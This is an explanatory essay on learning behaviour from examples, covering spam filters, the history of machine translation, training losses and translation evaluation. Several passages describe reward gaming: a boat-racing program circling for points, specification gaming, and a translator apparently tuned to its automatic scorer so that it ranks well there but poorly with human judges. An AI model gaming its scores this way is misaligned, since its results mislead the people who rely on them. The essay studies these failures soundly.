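# Learning behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules, and what this does and does not guarantee about safety

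## Three ways to tell a machine what to do: rules, rewards and examples

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns to act from recorded examples of someone doing a task. Engineers have used it since the 1980s to steer cars, and later to fly helicopters and control robot arms. Training a chat assistant on answers that people have written follows the same pattern. Imitation learning is one of three broad ways to tell a machine what to do. People can write rules for the machine to follow, define a score and let it learn by trial and error how to earn a high one, or show it examples of the task done well. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) starts from the same three options for robots and virtual characters, and prefers rewards and examples because behaviour is difficult to design by hand.

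Teaching a machine by example appeals to people worried about safety because much of what people want is hard to put into words, and a machine that follows a badly worded instruction literally can do damage. With examples, people can show the machine what they want instead of describing it. It is much less clear whether examples also determine what the machine will do in unfamiliar situations, or what goal it will pursue.

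An email filter is a simple illustration. It receives messages one at a time and puts each in the inbox or the junk folder.

### Writing the rules

The programmer Paul Graham first tried to filter spam with hand-written rules. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) reports that one simple rule, which flagged any message containing the word "click", caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection, with only 1.2% false positives (innocent messages wrongly flagged). He then spent about six months writing rule-based filters, but the last few percent of spam proved very hard to catch, and stricter filters flagged more innocent mail. A friend may also write "click", so the rule needs an exception for friends, and then another for a friend who writes from a new address.

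Rules also need to be updated. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that junk mail changes over time, so users have to keep retuning their rule sets, which is tedious and error-prone.

A deeper obstacle is that people often cannot say what rule they are following. Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, called the skills of real-time control "ordinarily tacit", meaning that the people who have them cannot explain them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Almost anyone can do this without being able to write down the forces involved.

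### Writing a score

The alternative is to specify only what counts as success and leave the method open. A reward function is a formula that scores situations or actions, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to obtain more of that reward. For the email program, the formula might award one point for every junk message kept out of the inbox. A program that puts all mail in the junk folder would then earn the maximum score. The designer could subtract points for each legitimate message lost, but would have to decide how many. Graham thought that for most users a lost message was about ten times as bad as a piece of junk, but someone waiting for a job offer might consider it far worse. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues say the general difficulty arises because users have only an implicit understanding of their own objective,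 and everyday tasks, unlike games, have no built-in score.

Even in a game, the score can reward the wrong behaviour. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program still scored on average 20% more than human players.

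In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for this kind of behaviour, which satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They show that even a trivial instruction, such as telling a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, leaves out conditions that the reward formula must include: the red block's bottom face must be high off the floor, its top face must be above its bottom face, and the two blocks must line up. Without the second condition, the robot can simply flip the block over. They also expect the problem to get worse as learning algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

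Part of the problem is that people tend to reward the steps they expect to lead to success. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what a person wants for its own sake with what the person believes will bring it about. The targets in the boat race are an example, since hitting them was supposed to go along with completing the course.

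### Supplying examples

OpenAI listed learning from demonstrations as one of the remedies. Most people would try to finish the race, so a program that imitated them would too, and nobody would have to write the reward.

Graham's second filter worked from examples. He gathered about 4,000 junk messages and 4,000 good ones, and had a program count how often each word appeared in each group. From those counts it calculated how strongly each word indicated junk. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 junk messages in 1,000 and flagged no good ones. The counts also revealed signs of junk he would hardly have thought of. The string "ff0000", the web code for bright red, turned out to be as good a sign as any pornographic term. Sahami and colleagues had likewise found that their learned filter readily outperformed an existing set of hand-written rules, although they fed many of the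 old rules' phrases into the new filter as evidence.

A policy is a rule or trained model that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For the email program, the situation is a message and the actions are "inbox" and "junk". A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing the task, stored as situations paired with the actions taken. A user who drags messages into folders for a year produces thousands of these pairs without meaning to. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation.

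Training needs a measure of how badly the predictions fit, and this is the training loss, the number that training reduces. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the usual choice for behaviour cloning, which is minus the average log-probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln π(a₁|s₁) + ln π(a₂|s₂) + … + ln π(a_N|s_N)]

Here N is the number of recorded pairs, s is a situation, a is the action the demonstrator took in it, and π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. Suppose the record holds three messages.

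| Message | What the user did | Policy's probability for that action | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery offer | Junk | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| Letter from a friend | Inbox | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Receipt from a shop | Inbox | 0.2 | 1.609 |

The last column adds up to about 1.94, so the loss is about 0.65. That is hardly better than the 0.69 for a policy that gives every action a probability of one half, even though the policy in the table favours the right folder for two of the three messages. The receipt accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, because the negative logarithm is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability. A training program then adjusts the policy's internal numbers, its parameters, in small steps that lower the loss. If those steps raise the probability for the receipt from 0.2 to 0.6 and leave the others unchanged, the loss falls to about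 0.28. It would reach zero only if the policy gave probability 1 to every recorded action.

This calculation does not take into account why the user kept the receipt. It also treats losing a friend's letter and seeing an advertisement as equally bad errors, so the builders of the early filters had to add by hand the judgement that losing the letter is worse. Sahami and colleagues let their filter call a message junk only when its estimated probability of being junk exceeded 99.9%, and Graham counted every word in the good pile twice. Both filters learned from examples but still contained a small written instruction about what mattered.

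### What a low loss settles

Anyone who trains a policy on examples can ask whether it matches those examples in familiar situations, whether it behaves well in new ones, and what goal it has learned.

The loss is direct evidence of how well a program handles familiar situations, but even there a low loss can mislead. A program that memorised every recorded message and its folder would reach a loss of zero and still be unable to sort new mail. Researchers therefore also measure the fit on examples they kept out of training. Sahami and colleagues trained on 1,538 messages and tested on 251 that had arrived later. Every message the best version of their filter marked as junk was junk, and it caught 98.3% of the junk in the test.

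New situations are harder, because the examples may not resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training examples and those a system meets in use. It can happen because the world changes, as when senders of junk mail change their wording, or because someone moves the system to a new setting. Graham's filter treated the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, as strong evidence that an email wasn't junk, because he received plenty of mail about it and no junk that mentioned it. The same filter would have lost some of its best evidence in a speech therapist's mailbox.

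In tasks like driving, the policy can cause the shift itself. A steering mistake moves the car, so the next view of the road may be one the demonstrator never recorded, whereas a mistake in sorting one message doesn't change the next. A policy can therefore have a low error on the demonstrator's situations but, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns, a large one on the situations it reaches when it runs, where small errors can compound. Gao and colleagues cite a comparison of learning methods on five simulated and three real robot tasks, in which a low loss on held-out examples did not guarantee that the robot completed the task.

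Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove bounds on how far a cloned policy can fall short of its demonstrator, mainly for cases where the policies that training can choose from include one that behaves exactly as the demonstrator does. These guarantees are relative to the demonstrator, who is not assumed to be any good, so a policy could meet them perfectly and still reproduce all of the demonstrator's faults.

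*A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early experiment in which three people each flew the same route 30 times in a flight simulator, from take-off through two turns to landing, while the simulator logged about 90,000 control actions. A learning program turned each pilot's log into simple rules for the controls. One rule for take-off pulled the stick back if the aircraft was moving and its nose was still low, and otherwise held the stick level. The resulting autopilots flew the route very smoothly because the learning program had removed many of the pilots' inconsistent movements. But an autopilot of this kind could fail entirely in a situation outside the range of the training flights.

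Bain and Sammut connected that brittleness with the fact that such controllers have "no representation of goals". The rules linked instrument readings to stick movements and contained nothing about reaching a runway, although someone watching a normal flight would naturally have said that the autopilot was trying to land. Separate hand-written code even determined when one stage of the flight ended and the next began.

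This is why an acquired objective has to be defined cautiously, as the goal, if any, that best explains what a trained system does in situations unlike its training examples. The flight autopilots perhaps had no such goal, because in unfamiliar situations they stopped flying properly. A different system might stay competent in an unfamiliar situation but do something its trainers never intended. Both would count as bad behaviour in new situations, but they are different faults and would need different repairs.

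A low loss is the objective of the training procedure, and not necessarily of the system it produces. During training, a program computes the loss and uses it to choose the next adjustment to the parameters. The finished email filter takes in a message and puts out two probabilities. It has no recorded answer to compare them with, and nothing in the procedure requires it to contain any representation of the loss.

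Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a parallel argument about reinforcement learning. It calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if the system reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A system can obtain a lot of reward in training without meeting this definition. In a later post on the site turntrout, Turner still holds that reward is not by definition a system's goal, but thinks it more likely than in 2022 that some systems will come to seek reward, partly because language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The same reasoning applies to the loss in behaviour cloning. A system trained to minimise loss does not necessarily aim to minimise it, though some systems may come to do so. A trained system's aims cannot be determined from the formula used in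 training.

A good score also doesn't show what a model has learned to respond to. Imagine two email filters with the same low loss on the same record. One responds to signs that a stranger is trying to sell something. The other responds mostly to bright red text, which in this record nearly always comes from such strangers. The filters agree on the recorded messages, and more messages of the same kind would not separate them. An email from a colleague who marks corrections in red would, because only the second filter is likely to mistake it for a sales message.

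## Machine translation: how paired texts replaced grammar rules

Paul Graham spent about six months writing spam-filter rules by hand before he turned to examples. Engineers wrote translation rules for more than thirty years before examples began to replace them, so translation gives a much longer record of what rules could do, where they failed and what examples added.

### Dictionaries and grammar rules

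On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer turned more than 60 Russian sentences into English in front of an invited audience. IBM had built the system with linguists from Georgetown University. It contained only 250 words and six grammar rules, but the demonstration made the front pages of the New York Times and other major American newspapers the next day, according to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The demonstration raised expectations that high-quality automatic translation would arrive soon.

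The 250 words came from seven fields, including law, chemistry and military affairs. According to Hutchins (1994), the linguists coded each word to show whether the machine should reverse the word order in English. Russian, for example, has "general major" where English has "major general". The dictionary entries for the two words carried matching codes, and when the machine found one after the other, it swapped them. Garvin (1967) explains in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment of 1954* that the designers took a few translation problems, separated the variables in each, and wrote each rule to handle one variable. For each item that required a decision, they specified a "decision cue", another item whose presence determined the choice.

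This works as long as somebody has foreseen the problem and found a reliable cue. In the larger systems that followed, the rules for word order soon became too complex and increasingly ad hoc, as Hutchins (2014) recounts in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell*. Researchers borrowed more systematic methods of sentence analysis from linguistics, but then ran into problems of meaning that they saw no straightforward way to solve.

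The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the best-known example of such a problem in 1960. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." English readers know that "pen" means a playpen here because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun and the sentence has the same structure in both senses. Bar-Hillel argued that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia to settle cases like this, and he considered the idea of supplying one absurd. Someone could write a rule about boxes and pens, but there are far too many facts of this kind to write down in advance.

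By 1964 the US government agencies paying for the research were worried about the lack of progress and had set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and twice as expensive, and that there was no immediate prospect of a useful system. The committee recommended spending on aids for human translators and on basic research instead. Hutchins notes that many people condemned the report as biased and short-sighted, but it virtually ended American research in the field for over a decade.

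Rule-based translation survived as a product. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970, and the Commission of the European Communities began using it in 1976. Systran used large dictionaries and rules for analysing and reordering sentences. Many readers of Russian scientific papers were content with a crude translation if it came quickly. In Canada, the Meteo system translated weather reports successfully from 1976. Bar-Hillel's objection applied to unrestricted text, whereas weather reports have a small vocabulary and repeat the same few sentence patterns, so rule-writers could foresee most of what they would contain.

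### Word pairs from the Canadian parliament

Around 1990 a group at IBM, several of whom had worked on speech recognition, published experiments with a system called Candide. It learned from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts paired with their human translations. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM eventually trained their models on nearly 1.8 million sentence pairs from those debates.

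The approach had an old pedigree. In a memorandum of 1949, before anyone had built a rule-based system, the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed methods of translation that drew on wartime code-breaking and on Claude Shannon's new theory of information. The IBM group followed Shannon in imagining a noisy channel. To translate a French sentence f, they pretended that its author had first thought of an English sentence e, which then passed through a channel that garbled it into French. The task is to recover the most probable original. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an English sentence given the French one is

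P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f)

P(f) is the same for every candidate, so the program can leave it out and search for the English sentence e with the largest P(e) × P(f|e).

P(e), the language model, measures how likely the sentence is as English. Engineers can estimate it from English text alone by counting how often each word follows the two before it. P(f|e), the translation model, measures how well the French matches the English. Because the language model gives bad English a low probability, the translation model can be useful even if it handles word order and grammar quite crudely.

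The translation model requires knowing which French words correspond to which English ones, but the parliamentary record pairs only sentences. The IBM group inferred the word correspondences with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between guessing the correspondences and re-estimating the probabilities from those guesses.

Two short pairs show how it works: "the house" with "la maison", and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program has no other information about either language, so it starts by giving each English word a 1/3 probability of producing each of the three French words.

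In the first round, the program has no evidence linking "la" to "the" rather than to "house", so it assigns half of "la" to each, and it splits every other French word the same way. Over the two pairs, "the" gets half of "la" twice, half of "maison" and half of "fleur", for a total of 2. "La" accounts for 1 of that 2, so the new probability that "the" produces "la" is 1/2, with 1/4 each for "maison" and "fleur". "House" gets half of "la" and half of "maison", so its probabilities become 1/2 and 1/2.

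In the second round the program splits the credit in proportion to the new probabilities. For "la" in the first pair, "the" and "house" both have probability 1/2, so each gets half the credit. For "maison", "house" has 1/2 and "the" has only 1/4, so "house" gets two-thirds and "the" gets one-third. Over both pairs, "the" now has credits of 1 for "la", 1/3 for "maison" and 1/3 for "fleur". These add up to 5/3, and dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. For "house", the credits are 1/2 for "la" and 2/3 for "maison", which give probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7.

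| English word → French word | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| the → maison | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| the → fleur | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| house → la | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| house → maison | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| house → fleur | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for "flower" follow the same pattern as those for "house". After more rounds, the program gives a probability close to 1 that "the" translates to "la" and "house" to "maison". It has built a tiny bilingual dictionary using only which words appeared in the same pairs.

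These rounds also lower a training loss. In the simplest IBM model, leaving aside some details about sentence length, the probability of "la maison" given "the house" is the average chance that the two English words produce "la", multiplied by the average chance that they produce "maison". This probability rises from 0.111 to 0.188 after one round and 0.198 after two, so the loss, which is minus its logarithm, falls from 2.20 to 1.67 and then 1.62. Even with a perfect dictionary the loss can't fall below 1.39, because the model ignores word order and doesn't require each word to be used once. With that dictionary, it gives "la maison", "maison la", "la la" and "maison maison" a probability of one quarter each. Because it ignores order, it also gives "la maison" the same probability whether the English is "the house" or "house the". The language model gives "the house" a higher probability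 because "house the" hardly ever appears in English text.

The IBM group's later models added probabilities for where a word would move and for how many French words an English word would produce, since "not", for example, usually becomes both "ne" and "pas". The group designed this structure itself and estimated the probabilities from counts in the paired texts.

The model's translation probabilities reflected its training data, the debates of the Canadian parliament. Brown and colleagues found that it translated "hear" as "bravo" with a probability of about 99%, because members constantly shouted "Hear, hear!" and the official translators wrote "Bravo!" A linguist would hardly have thought of that rule, which is correct for the debates but wrong for almost any other kind of English.

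ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tested Candide against Systran and other systems in 1992 and 1993. Judges rated translations into English for fluency (how well they read) and adequacy (how much of the original content they preserved). Adam Berger and colleagues at IBM reported that in 1993 Candide scored 0.58 for fluency against Systran's 0.54, but 0.67 for adequacy against Systran's 0.74. After a few years of work on examples, Candide's translations read slightly better than those of Systran, which had more than two decades of rule-writing behind it, but they lost more of the meaning. Both systems had improved on both measures since 1992.

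By then Candide, too, used hand-written rules. The version in the government tests first simplified the French, for example by reducing the many forms of a verb to a common root. Hutchins describes Candide as based purely on statistical methods, which is true of the first experiments but not of this version.

### From words to phrases

Single words are often the wrong unit to translate. The French phrase "pomme de terre" means "potato", but a word-by-word dictionary gives "apple of earth". Phrase-based systems, which dominated the field from the early 2000s, stored sequences of words with their translations.

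To build a phrase-based translation system, engineers first ran the IBM procedure from English to French and from French to English, and combined the results to map which words corresponded in each sentence pair. A program then extracted every pair of word sequences in which no word corresponded to a word outside the pair. If "pomme de terre" appeared in 100 extracted pairs and 80 of them paired it with "potato", that translation got a probability of 0.8. To translate a new sentence, the system tried many ways of cutting it into known phrases, translating each phrase and arranging the results, and kept the combinations with the best overall score.

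In this literature, a "phrase" is any sequence of words, including fragments like "house in the" that are not grammatical units. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu tried keeping only the phrases that were grammatical units. This made the translations worse because it discarded fragments that recorded how words behave next to each other.

The overall score combined several ingredients, such as the phrase probabilities, the language model and a penalty for moving phrases around, and each needed a weight. Och had a program adjust the weights until the system did as well as possible on an automatic test. The usual test was BLEU, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. BLEU calculates the fractions of single words, word pairs, triples and four-word runs in the output that also occur in a human translation. It multiplies the four fractions, takes the fourth root, and lowers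 the result if the output is too short.

Suppose a program translates a French version of Bar-Hillel's story, in which the word "parc" can mean a park or a playpen. The human translator has written "the box was in the playpen" and the program writes "the box was in the park". Five of the program's six words match, as do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 1/3, and its fourth root, the BLEU score, is about 0.76, which is very high for a sentence that puts the box in the wrong place. The correct translation "the box lay inside the playpen" would score zero, because it shares no run of three words with the human version. Researchers compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, where such accidents partly cancel out, but the score still measures shared wording rather than meaning.

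Hutchins lists BLEU and its successors, the growing supply of paired texts, and free software for processing those texts among the main reasons statistical translation succeeded. Researchers no longer needed in-depth knowledge of the languages involved. Google had used Systran for most of the languages in its online service, but replaced it with its own statistical system in 2007. Hutchins also warned in 2014 that human assessments of quality often differed widely from statistical measures.

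None of this solved Bar-Hillel's problem. A phrase-based system used a few neighbouring words to choose between meanings, and in "the box was in the pen" those words are little help because the clue is the toy box mentioned two sentences earlier.

### Neural networks and attention

From 2014, researchers replaced the phrase table, the word map and the separate language model with a single neural network, a large adjustable formula that they trained as a whole on sentence pairs. The network's encoder turns the source sentence into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses those numbers to produce the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the translation so far.

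This is behaviour cloning, with a human translator as the demonstrator. The situation is the source text and the translation so far, and the action is the next word. As with the email filter, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded action, which here is the word the translator chose. The model is therefore penalised for favouring a different word, even an equally good synonym.

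The earliest networks of this type encoded every source sentence, whatever its length, as one fixed-length list of numbers, and translation quality fell as sentences grew longer. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio proposed a remedy called attention. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each source word. Before producing each word of the translation, the decoder scores each list for its relevance to that word. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, and then takes the weighted average of the lists.

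For example, a network translating "la maison rouge" might have already produced "the" and given the three French words scores of 0, 1 and 3. Raising e to those powers gives 1, 2.7 and 20.1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The weighted average therefore consists mostly of the numbers for "rouge", and the decoder is likely to produce "red". No one programs in the rule that French adjectives often follow the noun. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the scores, because giving "rouge" a high weight at this point lowers the loss. The weights serve the same purpose as the IBM group's word correspondences, but the network learns to produce them together with everything else and recomputes them for each sentence. If engineers supply a whole passage, the weights can cover all of it, so a network translating Bar-Hillel's story can use the mention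 of the toy box when it translates "pen".

In 2016 Google began moving its online service to a neural system, starting with Chinese to English. Yonghui Wu and colleagues at Google reported that it reduced translation errors by an average of 60% compared with the phrase-based system. People rated the translations from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the phrase-based system averaged 3.69, the neural system 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The neural system closed about 60% of the gap between the old system and the humans. Google reported this share of the gap as the reduction in errors, so the figure doesn't mean that 60% of the mistakes in a typical document had disappeared. The raters also saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, which are easier to translate than whole documents. Even so, the improvement was large, and the field abandoned phrase-based systems within a few years. In 2017 another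 Google team introduced the transformer, a network built around attention, and today's language models descend from it.

### Language models as translators

A general language model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of which has nothing to do with translation. Some of the text is bilingual, and the rest contains many of the everyday facts, such as the relative sizes of boxes and pens, that Bar-Hillel thought nobody could supply. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions such as "translate this into Czech".

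The best public comparison of such systems is the yearly one at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where teams translate the same unseen texts and bilingual judges score the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 round compared 60 systems and that all but one of the outside teams used a language model. One of those teams was Systran, which once sold translation software built on grammar rules. Its fine-tuned language model finished between 13th and 16th in English-to-Japanese translation.

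Human judges marked errors and scored each passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs they judged. Professional human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them.

| Translation from English into | Best machine system | Its score | Human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 87.5 |
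| Japanese | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 78.5 |
| Chinese | Algharb | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Russian | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Maasai | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because different people gave them. The human translators were agency professionals, but nobody had checked their work as carefully as a published novel or a sworn legal translation, so beating them doesn't mean beating the best that people can do. Results like these still make it reasonable to ask whether a translator far better than any human would be safe, but that question needs separate examination. In the Maasai row, even the professional translation scored less than 10 out of 100, so something may be wrong with the judging or the translation, and the ranking means little.

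Some translation systems still use rules. The 2026 conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes an entry from the open-source project Apertium that combines dictionaries and translation rules for Northern Sámi. This language of northern Scandinavia has few speakers and little paired text to learn from.

Developers still have to decide which examples a translation model learns from, and human translations now play a small part. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere trained its latest translation model in five stages, using human-translated pairs only in the first. After that stage, the model translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so more random examples would have taught it little. The team therefore kept only documents that an early model had translated badly. For one set of examples, other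 models produced candidate translations, and an automatic judge decided which were good enough to keep. For another, one model marked the errors in the system's own draft, a second model corrected them, and training then made the corrected version more probable relative to the draft.

In the fourth stage, Cohere used reinforcement learning, with a language model's rating of each translation as the reward. The average quality score barely changed, going from 80.1% to 80.0%. Some aspects improved, but translation into a few less common languages got worse because the judging model was weak in those languages. A short final stage reversed most of the losses and raised the score to 81.8%. Translation systems now learn from scores as well as examples, so they can have the same problem as the boat-racing program.

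A translation system can score well on automatic measures without translating well. In the 2025 round, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one, but ranked considerably lower when people judged the translations. The WMT25 findings by Kocmi and colleagues suggest that this may be because its developers had used the same type of automatic scorer as a training signal. The gap was widest in Egyptian Arabic, where the system ranked first on the automatic measures but people gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect, and an automatic scorer can easily miss this error if its instructions don't specify the dialect.

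Human judgement is the better test, but it also depends on many decisions. For the 2025 round, the organisers chose English opinion pieces over plain news reports because opinion writers use more complex language. They used a model to select the hardest documents in three of the subject areas, and had people judge the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. The judges didn't always agree. On passages that all of them marked, the correlation between judges was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. In Serbian, some judges marked every word as an error because a system had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and gave such passages scores ranging from 10 to 90.

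*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) confirms that the ranking changes with the marking method, since any single score has to give more weight to some qualities than others. In that study, machine translations were more accurate than the human reference, but not necessarily better in other respects. No sensible marking method will settle how much accuracy should count compared with style.

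WMT (2026) planned to have people judge nearly all the systems in that year's round, instead of using automatic scores to choose which ones they would see. The organisers also attached instructions to the texts, such as to use a formal tone or particular technical terms, and said that ignoring them would count as a translation error, so a literal translation that would have been acceptable a year earlier could now lose marks.

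Automatic scores on the 2026 test texts put the newest general models well ahead of commercial translation services. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) compares dozens of systems on 20 of the language pairs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, when allowed to reason before answering, came first with 92.6 out of 100, followed by Qwen3.8-Max with 91.3. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 89, and Microsoft Translator scored 66.5. The top scores need some caution because the judges were DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself and an older Qwen model. Under a different judge, built on an OpenAI model, the DeepSeek and Qwen systems still led, but their lead over GPT-6.1-Sol shrank to less than two points. The language models' large lead over the commercial services hardly depends on the judge.

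Tencent's researchers had a practical reason to use machines as judges, since human annotators were less consistent. They asked ten annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English, and for a typical translation the annotators' scores had a standard deviation of almost 16 points out of 100. Repeated runs of the automatic judge varied by about 3 points. Consistent scores can still be wrong, but the automatic judge also agreed with an expert panel on which of two translations was better 59.9% of the time, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator. Neither figure is far above the 50% expected from a coin toss if there were no ties, because the candidates were so close in quality that it was hard for anyone to tell which was better.

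The human translations used for comparison are changing too. In 2026, WMT encouraged its translators to start from machine output and correct it, and planned to do without a human reference in many language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an automatic ranking in which human translations made by correcting a draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those written from scratch averaged 13.3. Translators may produce better work when they start from a good draft, or the automatic judge may favour wording that came from a machine, and only human judges can distinguish between these explanations.

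## What a learned translator is trained to aim at

A neural translator learns to predict the next word that a human translator wrote. People use it to get the meaning of the original in another language, and they expect good predictions to convey it, much as OpenAI's researchers expected a high score in a boat-racing game to go with finishing the race. Good predictions usually do preserve the meaning, but a system can predict translators' words well and still leave out meaning, invent it or guess at it.

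### The empty translation

A translation network gives a probability to every possible output, and engineers usually want the most probable one. They can't check every output, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are more possible outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Most systems of the 2010s therefore used beam search, which builds the translation from left to right and at each step keeps only a fixed number of the most probable beginnings, often ten.

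Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, described a search that is guaranteed to find the translation a model rates most probable. Each added word multiplies the translation's probability by a number below 1, so it can only fall as the translation grows. A program can therefore abandon any beginning that is already less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. They ran this exact search on all 2,169 sentences of an English-to-German news test. For 51.8% of them, the most probable output was empty, containing only an end-of-sentence marker.

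| Search method | Missed the most probable output | Empty outputs | BLEU (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one beginning | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Keep ten beginnings | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a good German translation has 20 words, and the network gives each one a probability of 0.7. That is a competent network, since much of the other 0.3 may go to synonyms and other acceptable word orders. The probability of the whole translation is 0.7 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.0008. If the network gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the sentence before the first word, the empty output is more probable than the good translation. A five-word translation would have a probability of about 0.17, well above that of the empty output, whereas a 40-word one would have a probability of less than one in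 a million. Stahlberg and Byrne found the same pattern: the empty output was the most probable one for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

Even a perfect predictor of human translators could rank a blank as the most probable translation. If a sentence offers two equally good choices at ten points, it has 1,024 good translations, and none of them can have a probability above 0.001. Now suppose that one sentence in 500 in the training data has a blank where its translation should be. A blank then has a probability of 0.002, which makes it the most probable output, even though 499 out of 500 sentences have a real translation. Stahlberg and Byrne regard the empty outputs as a fault in the model, and noisy training data is only one of several causes that researchers have suggested. When they ruled out translations less than a quarter as long as the source, the most probable remaining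 translation was still, in many cases, less than half as long as the source.

Beam search hid the problem because it discards unlikely beginnings early. At the first step of the example, the right first word has a probability of 0.7 and the end marker only 0.001, so the marker is unlikely to be among the ten beginnings that the program keeps. By the time the full translation's probability has shrunk to 0.0008, the program has long since discarded the empty output, so it never compares the two. Researchers had noticed that wider beams gave shorter translations, which was a symptom of this. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) plots the effect for an English-to-German system whose BLEU score peaked at a beam of ten and then fell. Searching more thoroughly for the output that best met the stated objective made the translations worse, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that these systems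 needed "just the right amount of beam search errors".

The usual remedy is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the length of the output, so that long translations are no longer penalised for each extra word. On the roughly half of the test where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, this raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4. Ordinary beam search, despite its search errors, scored 37.0. The problem occurred in more than one design. Of the four networks they tested, three gave their highest probability to the empty output for between 41% and 52% of sentences, and the strongest did so for 25.8%. Users never saw these blanks, but the good translations they did see came from the network and an imperfect search together. The network's probabilities alone were a poor guide to whether an output conveyed the meaning.

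### Invented content

A learned translator can also hallucinate, which *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) defines as producing fluent output that is partly or entirely unrelated to the source. This happens partly because a network that gets little information from a Dinka sentence can still lower its training loss by predicting words that often follow one another in English. Human translators almost never wrote "I can't read this" in the training data, so the examples don't train the network to stop when it can't translate a sentence.

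*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models' translations from languages with little training text. For Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, BLEU scores were around 10 out of 100 and hallucinations were common in every model. Translations of medical conversations were particularly bad, and in many cases the models invented the output for the whole set. Some outputs were random. Others were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, or translated the sentence and then added to it. Many had religious themes, perhaps because Bible translations make up much of the available text in small languages. Some were racist, sexist or violent, or spread misinformation, and a reader who doesn't know Dinka cannot tell that the original contains none of this.

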